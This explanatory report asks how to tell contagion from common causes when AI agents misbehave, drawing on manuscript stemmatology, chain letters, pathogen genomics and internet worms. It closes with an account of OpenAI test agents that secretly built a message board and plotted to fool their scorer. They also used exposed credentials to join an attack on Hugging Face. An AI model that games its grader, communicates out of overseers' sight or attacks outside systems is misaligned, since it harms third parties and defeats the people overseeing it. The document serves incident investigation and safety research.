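Suppose 1,000 agents have the same impossible task, and 200 of them give up on solving it honestly. Of those 200, 80% search for notes and 60% cheat, whether or not they search. Of the other 800, 5% search and 10% cheat, again whether or not they search. No agent influences another. Yet of the 200 agents that search (160 that gave up and 40 that didn't), 50% cheat, compared with 12.5% of the 800 that don't search. Matching agents by task won't remove this difference, since they all have the same task. The order of events may also suggest contagion, because an agent may give up, read the notes and then cheat, even though it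 would have cheated without reading them.

Aral and colleagues didn't face this problem, because adopting a phone service is unlikely to create friendships. They cautioned that their method would need extending for cases where the behavior affects who is in contact with whom.

The time at which a contact began can help distinguish contagion from a common cause. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues describe a pure form of homophily in which people act first and form links afterwards, as when two people meet because both already own the same game console. If an agent first cheated at 1:10 and first opened another agent's notes at 1:30, the notes didn't start its cheating, though they may have prolonged or worsened it. However, an agent's inclination to cheat may leave no trace before it looks for another agent's notes, so contact before cheating is weaker evidence for contagion than contact after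 cheating is against it.

A fairer comparison is between agents that searched and found something and agents that searched and found nothing. In the example, if some agents searched before anyone had posted a note, they should cheat about 50% of the time, just like those that searched later. If agents that find notes instead cheat 80% of the time, the notes probably matter. The comparison still requires early and late searchers to be otherwise similar, and they may not be if agents that take longer to give up are more reluctant to cheat. It also requires records of agents that found nothing, and the data METR's investigators had from the Hugging Face incident included no unexposed agents.

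## What can copied wording and inherited errors show?

When the record of contacts is incomplete, the agents' own text may fill some of the gaps. If copy A's note contains an odd typing error and the same error appears in copy B's commands, B probably got the text from A, directly or through another agent. Textual critics, who study how old books were copied and passed on, have used this kind of evidence for more than two hundred years.

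### A family tree from mistakes

Before printing, scribes copied books by hand, and they often copied earlier scribes' mistakes. In the *Handbook of Stemmatology* (Roelli, 2020), Paolo Chiesa explains how scholars use shared errors to draw a family tree of manuscripts. If several manuscripts share an error, it probably arose in one copy from which they all descend. Manuscripts that share a correct reading may have only the original in common, because any number of scribes can copy the same words accurately.

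Suppose five manuscripts tell the story of a king's voyage, and the king's own accounts survive, so we know what the original said:

| Detail | Original | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal on the ship | bear | bear | bear | boar | boar | boar |
| King's brother | present | present | present | present | absent | absent |
| Month of sailing | May | May | May | March | May | May |
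| Day of landing | Thursday | Thursday | Thursday | Thursday | Tuesday | Thursday |
| Number of ships | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

C, D and E probably descend from a lost manuscript whose scribe turned the bear into a boar. D and E also lack the king's brother, so they probably descend from a later copy in that line. E can't be a copy of D, because a scribe working only from D would have had no reason to change Tuesday back to Thursday. The number of ships shows in the same way that D isn't a copy of E. A and B agree on everything, but that doesn't show that they're close relatives, since two careful scribes could each have copied the original. Counting manuscripts would mislead us, because three of the five have a boar but all three probably got it from one scribe.

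Seneca's satire on the Roman emperor Claudius, for example, survives in three main manuscripts. Where Seneca wrote "missurus erat resonante", the oldest has the meaningless "missurus fratrae sonante". The other two have the correct words, which their scribes couldn't have got from the oldest.

An error is good evidence only if two scribes are unlikely to make it independently and a later scribe is unlikely to correct it. A scribe might easily write "boar" for "bear", so a careful editor would want another shared error before grouping C with D and E. *Error, indicative or significant* treats both qualities as matters of degree, and some scholars give different errors different weights.

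### Tracing copied text among people

Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, tried to draw such a tree for 33 versions of a chain letter, collected between 1980 and 1995. The letter promised luck to people who passed it on and misfortune to those who didn't. Its versions had 15 different titles and 25 names for the supposed author. To measure how alike two letters were, the researchers used a file compression program, which saves space by storing repeated passages only once. If K(x) is the compressed size of letter x, and K(x, y) is the size of letters x and y compressed together, their relatedness is:

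[K(x) + K(y)] / K(x, y) − 1

The similarity score is 0 for letters with nothing in common and 1 for identical letters. Software then used the scores to build a tree, which nearly always grouped letters that shared distinctive details.

Unfamiliar names changed the most, probably because a misspelled name looks no stranger than the right one. Some changes came in pairs. When a general who "lost his life" became a man who "lost his wife", "before his death" also had to become "before her death". Treating these as two independent signs of common descent would count the same evidence twice. One letter seemed to combine details from two branches of the tree, most likely because its writer had two versions. An agent that reads several notes before writing its own can easily do the same, and a tree that allows each text only one parent will then be wrong.

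The same measure flagged two students' programming assignments as unusually alike, although their instructor saw no obvious sign of copying. The students, who were promised immunity, said they had discussed how to tackle the problem but hadn't otherwise worked together. Bennett and colleagues thought the program might have detected the effect of that discussion. That is possible, but we can't tell from one pair of students how often two people who never spoke would write equally similar programs.

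Email petitions leave a much better record, because each signer adds a name to the bottom of the list before forwarding the letter. For *Tracing information flow on a global scale using Internet chain-letter data*, Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2008) gathered 637 copies of a petition against the Iraq war and linked each name to the one below it. Some people had reordered, dropped or replaced names, so the links didn't quite form a tree. The researchers kept the tree whose links had the most support across the copies, which left 18,119 people. The median signer was 288 steps from the start, and no more than 82 people were at any one distance. A second petition, with 316 copies and 13,052 people, had a similar shape.

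In the Iraq tree, 94% of signers had exactly one known follower. But signers appear in the tree only if they, or someone further down the chain, posted a copy publicly, so many side branches are probably missing. An investigator who recovers only a few agents' notes could likewise mistake a wide outbreak for a long, narrow chain.

In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) studied nearly complete records of 4,087 texts that Facebook users had copied into their status updates, over 460 million times in total. For each post, they looked for the most similar earlier post by a friend, using the time between posts to break ties. In one popular text about health care, 11% of copies introduced a change. Some people replaced "the rest of the day" with "the next 24 hours", and later copies of their versions kept the new wording.

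Identical changes didn't always come from copying. One text asked people to add their place of birth, and many independently added the same place because they were born in the same big cities. Other copies ended with "ago comment like unlike write", Facebook page labels that someone had selected by accident. Hardly anyone would type those words on purpose, so they are strong evidence that somebody copied the text from Facebook. They are weaker evidence of which friend that person copied, since many people could select the same labels by accident.

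Even when agents have clearly copied a text, they may not have copied it from one another. According to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), seven templates made up 16.1% of all messages on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Some repetition on the site came from coordinated spam, and some from models stuck in loops. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined a Moltbook post that asked readers to include its full text in all their future posts. Seven accounts, probably run by one person, made most of the copies, posting at equal rates. A few other agents reposted it, but there was no sign that anyone copied it from them, and the reposting stopped when the seven accounts did.

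### Combining mutations with dates

Viruses also accumulate copying errors, which epidemiologists use to work out who infected whom. In *Bayesian Reconstruction of Disease Outbreaks by Combining Epidemiologic and Genomic Data*, Jombart, Cori and colleagues (2014) scored possible infectors by the time between two cases and the number of mutations separating their viruses.

Suppose patient C caught a virus from either A or B, and the virus picks up an average of one mutation per infection. Judging by the dates alone, A is twice as likely as B to be the source. But C's virus differs from A's by three mutations and is identical to B's. If mutations follow a Poisson distribution, an infection has a 37% chance of producing no mutations and a 6% chance of producing three. C's virus is therefore about six times as likely to look as it does if it came from B. Combined with the dates, this makes B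 about three times as likely as A to be the source.

Jombart and colleagues applied their method to 13 virus genomes from the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore. An earlier study had suggested that one of the patients brought in the disease separately. This patient's virus had four mutations that the first patient's lacked. A third patient's virus had one of the four, as we would expect if the virus had passed from the first patient to the third and then gained three more mutations on the way to the suspected separate case. The dates also allowed this route. However, the method found a well-supported infector for only half of the cases.

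One reason for such uncertainty is that viruses often pass from person to person unchanged. Suppose B and C have identical viruses with one mutation that A's lacks. B may have infected C, or C may have infected B. A may also have infected an untested person who then infected both. Campbell, Strang and colleagues simulated outbreaks of ten diseases in *When are pathogen genome sequences informative of transmission events?* (2018). Under one of their two models, the average number of mutations between infector and infected was below one for eight of the ten. For two kinds of bacteria, more than 90% of the genomes in an outbreak were identical. When agents paste a note word for word, the copies are also identical, so only the times can show which agent had it first.

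More mutations make transmission easier to reconstruct, but the result can still be uncertain. Didelot, Gardy and Colijn (2014), in *Bayesian Inference of Infectious Disease Transmission from Whole-Genome Sequence Data*, allowed for several variants of a germ in one patient, and their reconstructions stayed quite uncertain even when the germ mutated quickly. An agent that keeps three versions of a note and passes on only one would create similar uncertainty. Missing cases add to the problem, as *Characterizing the informativeness of pathogen genome sequence datasets about transmission* found for the spread of disease between groups. Campbell, Cori and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian inference of transmission chains*, responded to these limits by adding records of who had met whom. For agents, the equivalent is a log of which notes each one opened.

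### Identical text without contact

Two scribes are unlikely to independently invent the same odd phrase, but two copies of an AI model might. For example, the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission" appeared in separate runs of Anthropic's fiction workshop. A textual critic who found that title in two manuscripts would be almost certain that one scribe had copied the other, or that both had copied a third.

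In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how common such repetition is. They asked each of a large set of models 100 open-ended questions and collected 50 answers per question. They scored the similarity of the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models sometimes gave the same answer word for word. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

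Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same question will be fairly similar even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and style. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs of answers with different ideas typically had a similarity score of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the original effect remains.

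The dispute is largely about whether models repeat themselves more than people do, and neither team has the human data to settle it. An investigator needs to know only how often this model, given this task, would write this text without having seen A's note. But Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies here too, because almost any match will look like copying if the investigator compares B's text with text from unrelated tasks.

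### How much a match is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a match favors copying:

LR = P(match if B copied from A) / P(match if B wrote independently)

Multiplying the odds of copying before we saw the match by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose A and B both compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of the metaphors used a river. If B would use a river 95% of the time after copying from A and 80.5% of the time otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.805, or 1.18. This would raise a 50% probability of copying to only 54%. In a real case, the investigator would want the rate for B's own model and task, and an exact phrase would be rarer than the general idea.

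Suppose A's note mentions a temporary directory called "job-c81e5d", and the same name appears in B's commands. Each of the last six characters can be any of 16 digits or letters, so there are 16⁶, or about 16.8 million, possible names. If half the agents that copy from the note keep the name, the ratio is 0.5 × 16.8 million, or about 8.4 million.

That figure is valid only if a random number generator picked the name. If the model made the name up, some names may be much more likely than others. To check, the investigator can run the model 1,000 times on the same task without the note. If the name never appears, its true rate is probably below 0.3% (the 95% upper limit). The ratio is then at least about 167, which is still enough to raise a probability of 50% to more than 99%.

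A match found by searching the whole fleet is weaker evidence than a match between two agents already under suspicion, because the search compares many more pairs. A fleet of 1,000 agents contains 499,500 pairs. If each agent gets one random name of this kind, there is about a 3% chance that some pair will match by accident.

The unexposed runs should have the same model version, instructions and task as B, and should have reached a similar stage of the work. They can then also reveal some common causes. If the name came from an example in the instructions, or from a manual the model memorized in training, it should turn up in some of these runs. But if A and B both took it from a file that the unexposed runs didn't include, the investigator will wrongly conclude that one copied the other. Manuscripts D and E likewise share an error although neither scribe copied the other.

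Proof that B copied A's words doesn't show that A caused B's misbehavior. B may have quoted A's note to warn other agents about it, or may have deleted its own backups before reading the note.

### Which marks are informative

Random strings are the best evidence of copying, because an agent that hasn't seen them has almost no chance of producing them. Shared mistakes are less reliable evidence here than in manuscripts, because copies of a model often make the same mistakes without any contact, as they did in the Hanabi experiment. A shared mistake is therefore good evidence only if unexposed runs rarely make it. A misspelling such as "bakcups" may well pass this test, but an agent may correct it while copying, so its absence is only weak evidence that no copying took place.

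Details that B had no reason to include can be just as useful. Suppose A writes in a note that clearing the backups took 14 minutes, and B gives the same figure in its own report, though the job took two minutes on B's machine. B most likely got the number from A's note or a shared source.

Names and formats that suit the task are usually poor evidence of copying, because many agents would call a file "notes.md" or put the date at the top of a report without an example to follow. Anyone who takes the shared naming conventions and mailboxes on the OpenAI agents' message board as signs of copying has to rule out the possibility that the agents came up with them independently.

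An operator can also mark notes in advance to trace how they spread. The server that holds a notes file could add a new random string to each copy of a note it hands out, and record which agent received which string. If B's text contains a string that the server gave only to A, B got the note through A and not directly from the file. The strings work like the list of names on a petition. A provenance log, which Reid and colleagues want shared files to carry, does a similar job. It's safer for the server to keep this log than for the agents to do so, because they might garble it as some of the petition signers did.

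A missing marker is much weaker evidence than a matching one. If agents keep the marker in only 30% of copies, it will be missing from 70% of copied texts and from nearly all independent ones. The likelihood ratio is about 0.7, which reduces a 50% probability of copying to about 41%. The marker's position may matter. On Facebook, four-word sequences from the middle of a text survived in 70% of other versions on average, and those from the end in 50%. People often select text carelessly with a mouse, which agents don't do, so an operator should test where agents preserve markers best. The test should also check that the marker doesn't change how agents respond to the note.

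Paraphrasing removes most of these marks. Suppose A writes "clear /bakcups first, it fixes the build (14 minutes, see job-c81e5d)" and B writes "Deleting old backups resolves the build failure." The misspelling, the number and the directory name are gone, and an unexposed copy might easily have written B's sentence. A compression program would find little in common between the two. An embedding would probably give them a high similarity score, but Schaeffer and colleagues found such scores only modestly useful for telling whether two answers express the same idea. Two copies can also have the same idea independently.

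Agents that summarize their earlier work to save space may paraphrase a note before they act on it, so an operator should keep the full text of what each agent read as well as the summary. An access log also helps, since it records that B opened the note even if B later reworded it.

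## How do security investigators tell a worm from many separate break-ins?

Suppose a thousand companies discover on the same morning that someone has broken into their web servers through the same flaw. The break-ins may have spread by contagion, through a worm, which is a program that copies itself from computer to computer and uses each infected computer to attack others. They could also have a common cause, as in mass exploitation, where one attacker uses the flaw against many servers and none of those servers attacks any others.

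Investigators try to find out where each attack came from, because a worm and a series of separate break-ins both need a flaw that all the victims share. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw behind the Code Red worm of July 2001 more than three weeks before the main outbreak. Installing the fix would have protected every victim from the worm, but it would also have protected them if one person had attacked them all by hand.

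### Victims that start attacking

Many worms look for victims by sending data to random internet addresses. Researchers can watch this with a network telescope, a large block of addresses that almost no computers use. Nobody has a good reason to contact these addresses, so anything that arrives is suspicious. The telescope at the University of California, San Diego covered about 1/256 of all addresses at the time, so it received about one in 256 of a worm's random probes. Each probe included the address of the machine that sent it.

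In mass exploitation, the probes come from the attacker's own machines. With a worm, the number of sources grows with the number of victims, because each infected machine starts probing others. An attacker who already controls thousands of computers can also produce thousands of sources, so investigators check whether the new sources are recent victims.

Moore, Shannon and Brown's *Code-Red* counted a machine as infected once it had sent at least two probes to addresses where no computer existed. By this measure, Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours on July 19, 2001, with a peak of about 2,000 new infections a minute. The count grew exponentially from 11:00 to 16:30 UTC, then more slowly. This S-shaped curve, called logistic growth, is typical of random-scanning worms, which waste more and more probes on machines they have already infected. The curve doesn't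 prove that a worm is responsible, since the gradual release of a faulty update can produce a similar one.

Comparing two versions of Code Red gives better evidence. The first version appeared on July 12 and spread slowly. A mistake in its random number generator made every copy probe the same addresses in the same order, so new victims mostly attacked machines that were already infected or didn't have the flaw. The version that caused the outbreak a week later was almost identical, except that each copy made its own list of addresses. This change mattered because the victims were attacking other machines, and it would have made no difference if all the attacks had come from one machine.

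The mistake also helped identify the first victims. Moore and colleagues worked out which addresses the first version would probe, and the first three machines to contact the telescope weren't on the list. The worm couldn't have found those three by itself, so the researchers concluded that somebody had broken into them and planted it.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. In an hourly log, nearly all the victims would have appeared to fail at once. Slammer followed the logistic curve closely at first, but within about three minutes it was running short of network capacity for the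 data it sent, and its growth slowed sooner than the curve predicted. A poor fit to the later part of the curve is therefore weak evidence against a worm.

Telescopes can miss infected machines. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses in Slammer's first half hour, but errors in the worm's random number generator confined each copy to part of the internet, and some copies never probed the telescope. During Code Red, a half-hour gap in the data made 7,700 victims seem to appear in a single minute, which could have been mistaken for a coordinated attack. CodeRedII, a later and unrelated worm, waited a day after infecting a machine before it began to spread, so anyone who checked the machine's logs from around the time it started attacking others would have found nothing unusual.

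A worm can disrupt machines that never spread it. Code Red's probes crashed routers and printers that it couldn't infect. An investigator who looked only at the printers would have found many simultaneous failures and no sign that one printer had affected another, although the probes had come from infected web servers.

### Reconstructing who infected whom

The Witty worm, released in March 2004, infected about 12,000 machines in 75 minutes through a flaw in security software. In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) used the worm's code to work out what individual machines had done.

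Witty chose its targets with a pseudo-random number generator, a formula whose output looks random but follows a fixed sequence. Each number X determines the next:

X_(i+1) = (a X_i + b) mod 2³²

Here a and b are constants that anyone could read in the worm's code, and "mod 2³²" means to take the remainder after division by 2³². Each number has 32 binary digits. Witty formed the target's address from the first 16 digits of one number and the first 16 of the next. It used the first 16 digits of a third number to choose a port, which is a numbered entry point on the target. All of these digits appear in the packet, the unit of data that the worm sent.

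The researchers needed only the last 16 binary digits of the first number to recover all of it, so they tried all 65,536 possibilities. On average, about two gave the right second number, and only one also gave the right third number. They could therefore use a single packet to calculate the numbers that came before and after it.

After every 20,000 packets, Witty tried to damage one of the machine's disks. If it found the disk, it restarted the sequence from a new number, the time in milliseconds since the machine had last started up. Two starting numbers set ten minutes apart therefore had to differ by about 600,000. For machines where the sequence restarted often enough, Kumar and colleagues used these differences to pick out the true starting numbers from hundreds or thousands of candidates, and could then list every packet the machine had sent.

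To find which machine infected a new victim, the investigators looked for machines that had sent it a packet in the ten seconds before it first appeared at the telescope. The infected machines together sent about 4 million packets a second, or 40 million in ten seconds, to more than 4 billion possible addresses, so the chance that two of them had sent a packet to the same victim in that time was only about 1%.

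One source never followed the sequence and sent packets of a single size to a restricted set of addresses. It appeared almost at the start of the outbreak. Kumar and colleagues concluded that it was running a different program, which the attacker had used to launch the worm. They traced it to a European internet provider and gave its address to the police. An investigator looking only for the earliest infected machine might have picked one of the first victims instead.

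### The dispute over Witty's first ten seconds

Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, counted 110 infected machines in the worm's first ten seconds. They put the chance that a single copy could have found so many at less than 1 in 10⁶⁰⁷, and inferred that the attacker either had a list of vulnerable machines or already controlled them. Kumar and colleagues found that 110 machines at one US military site had appeared in those ten seconds, and they also favored a list. On this view, Witty began as mass exploitation and then spread as a worm.

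The security firm Errata Security (2014) argued that the worm had simply spread very fast. Some of the vulnerable software ran on devices that monitor all the traffic on a network, and a packet could infect such a device without being addressed to it. A machine that sends 1,000 random packets a second takes about 50 days, on average, to hit one particular address, but only about a quarter of a second to hit a block containing 1/256 of all addresses. The tiny probability that Shannon and Moore calculated applies only if all victims are equally hard to reach, so it isn't evidence against a worm that can infect monitoring devices.

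Errata Security tested the two accounts using leftover bytes in the packets. Each machine sent copies of the packet that had infected it, at random lengths. When a copy was longer than the original, the machine filled the extra space with whatever was in its memory. The attacker's packets were 647 bytes long and the worm's shortest were 768, so each machine that the attacker infected directly had to add at least 121 bytes of its own. Every machine later infected through it received those bytes too.

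If the attacker had started with a list of a hundred machines, there should have been about a hundred different versions of the 121 bytes, but Errata Security found only two. It also traced four generations of infection within the first third of a second, often with less than a millisecond between one machine and the next. A short packet cuts off the newer bytes and makes a machine look closer to the source than it was, but this error can't make a hundred starting points look like two.

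Kumar and colleagues had considered monitoring devices as the explanation but rejected it because many of the early victims began sending packets before any infected machine had sent one to their local block of 65,536 addresses. Errata Security's account suggests that the devices had addresses from one Army base but monitored networks at others. If so, a search for packets sent to the devices' own block would have missed the packets that infected them.

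Errata Security seems to have the better case, because the leftover bytes directly link victims to one another. Its opponents inferred a common source largely from speed and the lack of a visible route. An attacker could have forged those bytes, but only by inventing a consistent family tree of infections in advance.

### One attacker, or none

In May 2023, the criminal group Clop stole data from organizations that used MOVEit Transfer, a program for sending large files. The group exploited a flaw unknown to the program's maker to install malicious code on the servers, then used that code to take files. More than 2,000 organizations eventually lost data. Many servers contained nearly identical copies of the code, as they would have after a worm, but Clop had installed every copy itself, and the servers didn't attack other servers.

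British Airways, the BBC and the pharmacy chain Boots all lost staff records because they used the same payroll company, Zellis, which used MOVEit. The thieves took the records from Zellis and didn't need to break into the customers' own systems. The list of victims could still suggest contagion, because on a map of business relationships the theft appears to pass from Zellis to its customers.

A faulty configuration file, not an attack, caused the outage of July 19, 2024. The security company CrowdStrike sent the file to Windows computers running its software, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Computers that were offline throughout those 78 minutes generally did not crash, even if they shared an office network with computers that did. Every crashed computer had received the file from CrowdStrike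 rather than from another crashed computer, so disconnecting one would not have protected the others.

### Worms that use stolen accounts

Programmers who write in JavaScript often download ready-made code, called packages, from a public registry called npm. In September 2025, a worm named Shai-Hulud began spreading through it. *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (CSA Singapore, 2025), from the Singapore government's cybersecurity agency, traced the start to one package. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (CISA, 2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, put the total at more than 500 packages. The worm stole developers' passwords and access keys, then logged in to npm as those developers to publish more infected code (NCSC New Zealand, *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem*, 2025).

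The source of an attack is harder to interpret here than with Code Red. Each infected package came from its usual publisher's account, as it would have if one criminal had bought a thousand stolen passwords and used them all. Investigators need to know whether each account was taken over because its owner had installed an already infected package.

A successor called ChainDrop began on August 4, 2026, when someone added malicious code to a popular package called keyv. According to Datadog Security Labs, the first change came at 09:02:37 UTC, and the same account made similar changes to other projects a few minutes later. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reported that the worm infected 444 packages and 2,212 versions in under four hours. Two days later, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reported more than 1,300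 versions, so the counts are rough.

Elastic Security Labs found the same malicious file under two names. One name appeared in packages from the keyv project, which the attacker had compromised directly, and the other in packages that the worm reached later. A search for matching code would have put all these packages in one group. The file names distinguish the packages the attacker compromised directly from those the worm infected, but they don't show which package infected which.

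Shai-Hulud code appeared again in October 2026, in an npm package called tensorlake. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), the code can republish infected packages. That ability alone doesn't show that an earlier victim infected tensorlake, since an attacker can release old code again.

### What carries over to AI agents

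A provenance log gives an operator the kind of record that Kumar and colleagues had to reconstruct. An investigator can use it to check whether misbehaving agents went on to write text that other misbehaving agents read, as a worm's victims attack other machines. If all the input the agents shared came from the operator, the incident looks more like the CrowdStrike outage.

An agent that summarizes everyone's notes or checks their work is like Witty's monitoring devices, because it reads far more than an ordinary agent. It may pick up a bad idea within seconds and pass it to the whole fleet in its next summary. The other agents would then seem to fail at the same time, and an investigator who assumed that all agents read equally often might rule out contagion too soon.

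Investigators may even be able to build a small network telescope for AI agents, such as a mailbox that no task requires any agent to use. Messages there would show which agents were contacting others without being asked, although some would be harmless.

Other methods depend on features of worms that AI agents lack. Every machine infected with the Witty worm ran the same code, so researchers could recognize an infection from one packet and calculate what the machine would do next. An agent can paraphrase what it read, and nobody can calculate its next hundred actions from one message.

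The most important difference between agents and servers is that agents can start misbehaving spontaneously. No server starts running the Witty worm by itself, so a single plausible source is strong evidence of how a server was infected. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 agents have read a misbehaving agent's note, and that every agent has a 5% chance of misbehaving whether or not it reads the note. About 50 agents will misbehave, and about 45 of them will have a plausible source in the log, even though the note had no effect. Investigators can discover this only by comparing them with the 100 agents that didn't read the note, about 5 of which will also misbehave.

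## What did the OpenAI message-board incidents show?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. Their report contains strong evidence for both a common cause and contagion.

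The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, to prove that it had got in. From July 7 onward, OpenAI started tens of thousands of these agents. They ran in separate environments but downloaded software through the same package server. Wijk and colleagues found that any agent could create a directory on that server whose name the others could read. On the evening of July 8, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 used a directory name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

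Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But they believed that the scorer, the program that graded them, would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI ran no such check, and the computed flags would have earned full marks.

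### Conditions the agents shared

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the test's targets are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been assigned one of these targets. The test also led them to the same place, the package server. An agent that has to break into a published program may well try to download other versions of it, and downloads came from that server.

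Agents invented the message board more than once. By 17:00 UTC on July 8, some were already using a different method to leave messages elsewhere on the server. PHASEONE10841 had no information about this board when it started its own several hours later. If PHASEONE10841 had never run, another agent would probably have started a board eventually. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the company's models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, and OpenAI had erased one just before this test began.

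Identical weights may not be necessary either. The law firm Steptoe points out that most of the agents that used GitHub as a message board in the UK AI Security Institute's tests ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5. But later agents in those tests found what earlier ones had left, so some of them used the board without having thought of it themselves.

The agents' false belief about the scorer is harder to classify. They based it on the published ExploitGym paper, which is a common cause for every agent that read it, but they also passed it on through the board. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent asked PHASEONE10841, which had the same task, for its notes. PHASEONE10841 replied that the scorer was strict about how agents got their flags. The new agent could have picked up the mistake from the paper or from the reply. Textual critics have the same difficulty when a scribe owned two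 manuscripts with the same error and could have copied it from either.

### A convention invented twice and then copied

By the evening of July 9, the board's main directory held so many entries that listing them had become a nuisance. At 21:13 UTC, an agent called AIC71C created a separate mailbox and asked for replies there, but nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later, an agent called 23619E ran into the same problem and created an inbox for itself. It reasoned that this would be a new convention, so Wijk and colleagues believe it hadn't got the idea from AIC71C.

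Other agents were slow to adopt the inbox. A few minutes after inventing it, 23619E wanted to write to an agent with the same task and found that the other agent had no inbox. That agent took about five hours to use 23619E's inbox, and by July 11 it had made its own. Eight hours after 23619E's invention, an inbox labeled H3BLOSC appeared. Seven minutes later, another agent inspected it, decided to adopt the new convention, and made its own inbox, which eventually held 124 entries. By the end of July 13, agents had sent about 19,500 messages using mailboxes of some kind.

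An overcrowded directory is enough to explain why AIC71C and 23619E had the same idea. But the agent that followed H3BLOSC had opened a particular inbox, acted within minutes, and referred to the convention in its reasoning. The names are also consistent with copying, since H3BLOSC's inbox and the copy both have an underscore after "INBOX" and 23619E's doesn't. The underscore alone would be weak evidence, because many agents might add one.

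The agents' reasoning shows that at least one of them, 23619E, did not get the convention from AIC71C. An investigator with only a list of directory names and dates would probably have concluded that AIC71C started the convention and everyone else followed. The search for examples may have missed earlier copying.

### How the attack spread

The attack grew out of a series of messages. On the morning of July 9, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain other models' attempts at a similar test, and asked whether anyone on the board had credentials. A day later, an agent called 38148c found two working credentials that someone had exposed on the internet, and posted them. At about 04:40 UTC on July 11, 38148c found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it on the board.

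Around that time, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. The share soon rose above 90%, growing rapidly around 06:00 and surging again around noon.

The figure of over 90% covers only the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. This matters because OpenAI started more batches of agents on July 10 and 11, and if the new agents had been more aggressive, the share could have risen without any agent changing its behavior. Among the 533, the increase has to come from agents that were already on the board. If the 20% refers to the same group, at least 370 of them switched to the attack, although some may have joined only briefly.

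Agents that found the board were probably more willing to cheat than most, but they were presumably just as willing on July 10. A common cause could still explain the jump if something else changed for all of them that morning. The report's best candidate is a wave of system resets around midnight, but it came several hours before the jump, and a reset alone wouldn't point an agent toward Hugging Face.

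We can also follow individual decisions. An agent called MARB051 saw the news, judged it more important than its current project, and switched. It then posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organize the attack. On the board's wider projects, many agents did work they were assigned. The newcomer that had taken over PHASEONE10841's notes sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it.

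Some agents even gave up their chance of passing the test. Coordinators recruited volunteers for experiments that could end an agent's run or make its task impossible. One recruit still had a very large budget and worried that stopping would forfeit its chance. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it agreed, partly because it thought its chance was already close to zero. Since all the agents wanted to pass, that shared goal can't explain why this one gave up, but the other agents' messages can.

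Messages sometimes prevented misbehavior. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a restricted dataset and request access. Another agent refused because this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the plan, citing the veto. Since it had asked for a decision and then followed it, we can be fairly confident that it would have gone ahead if the answer had been yes.

### The agents' stated reasons

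Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, from about 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on July 11, and list each one's apparent reasons for joining. Most of the 100 had several apparent reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
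| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

Between 25 and 46 agents mentioned an assignment or their peers, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Contagion could still account for more than 46 of the 100. Agents on the board had wanted information about the scorer since July 9, and by the morning of July 11 a message on the board had given them a new place to look for it. An agent could honestly give the scorer as its only reason and still have joined only because of that message.

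Every agent in the table joined the attack, so the table can't show whether agents with a particular reason were more likely to join than agents without it. The investigators also didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

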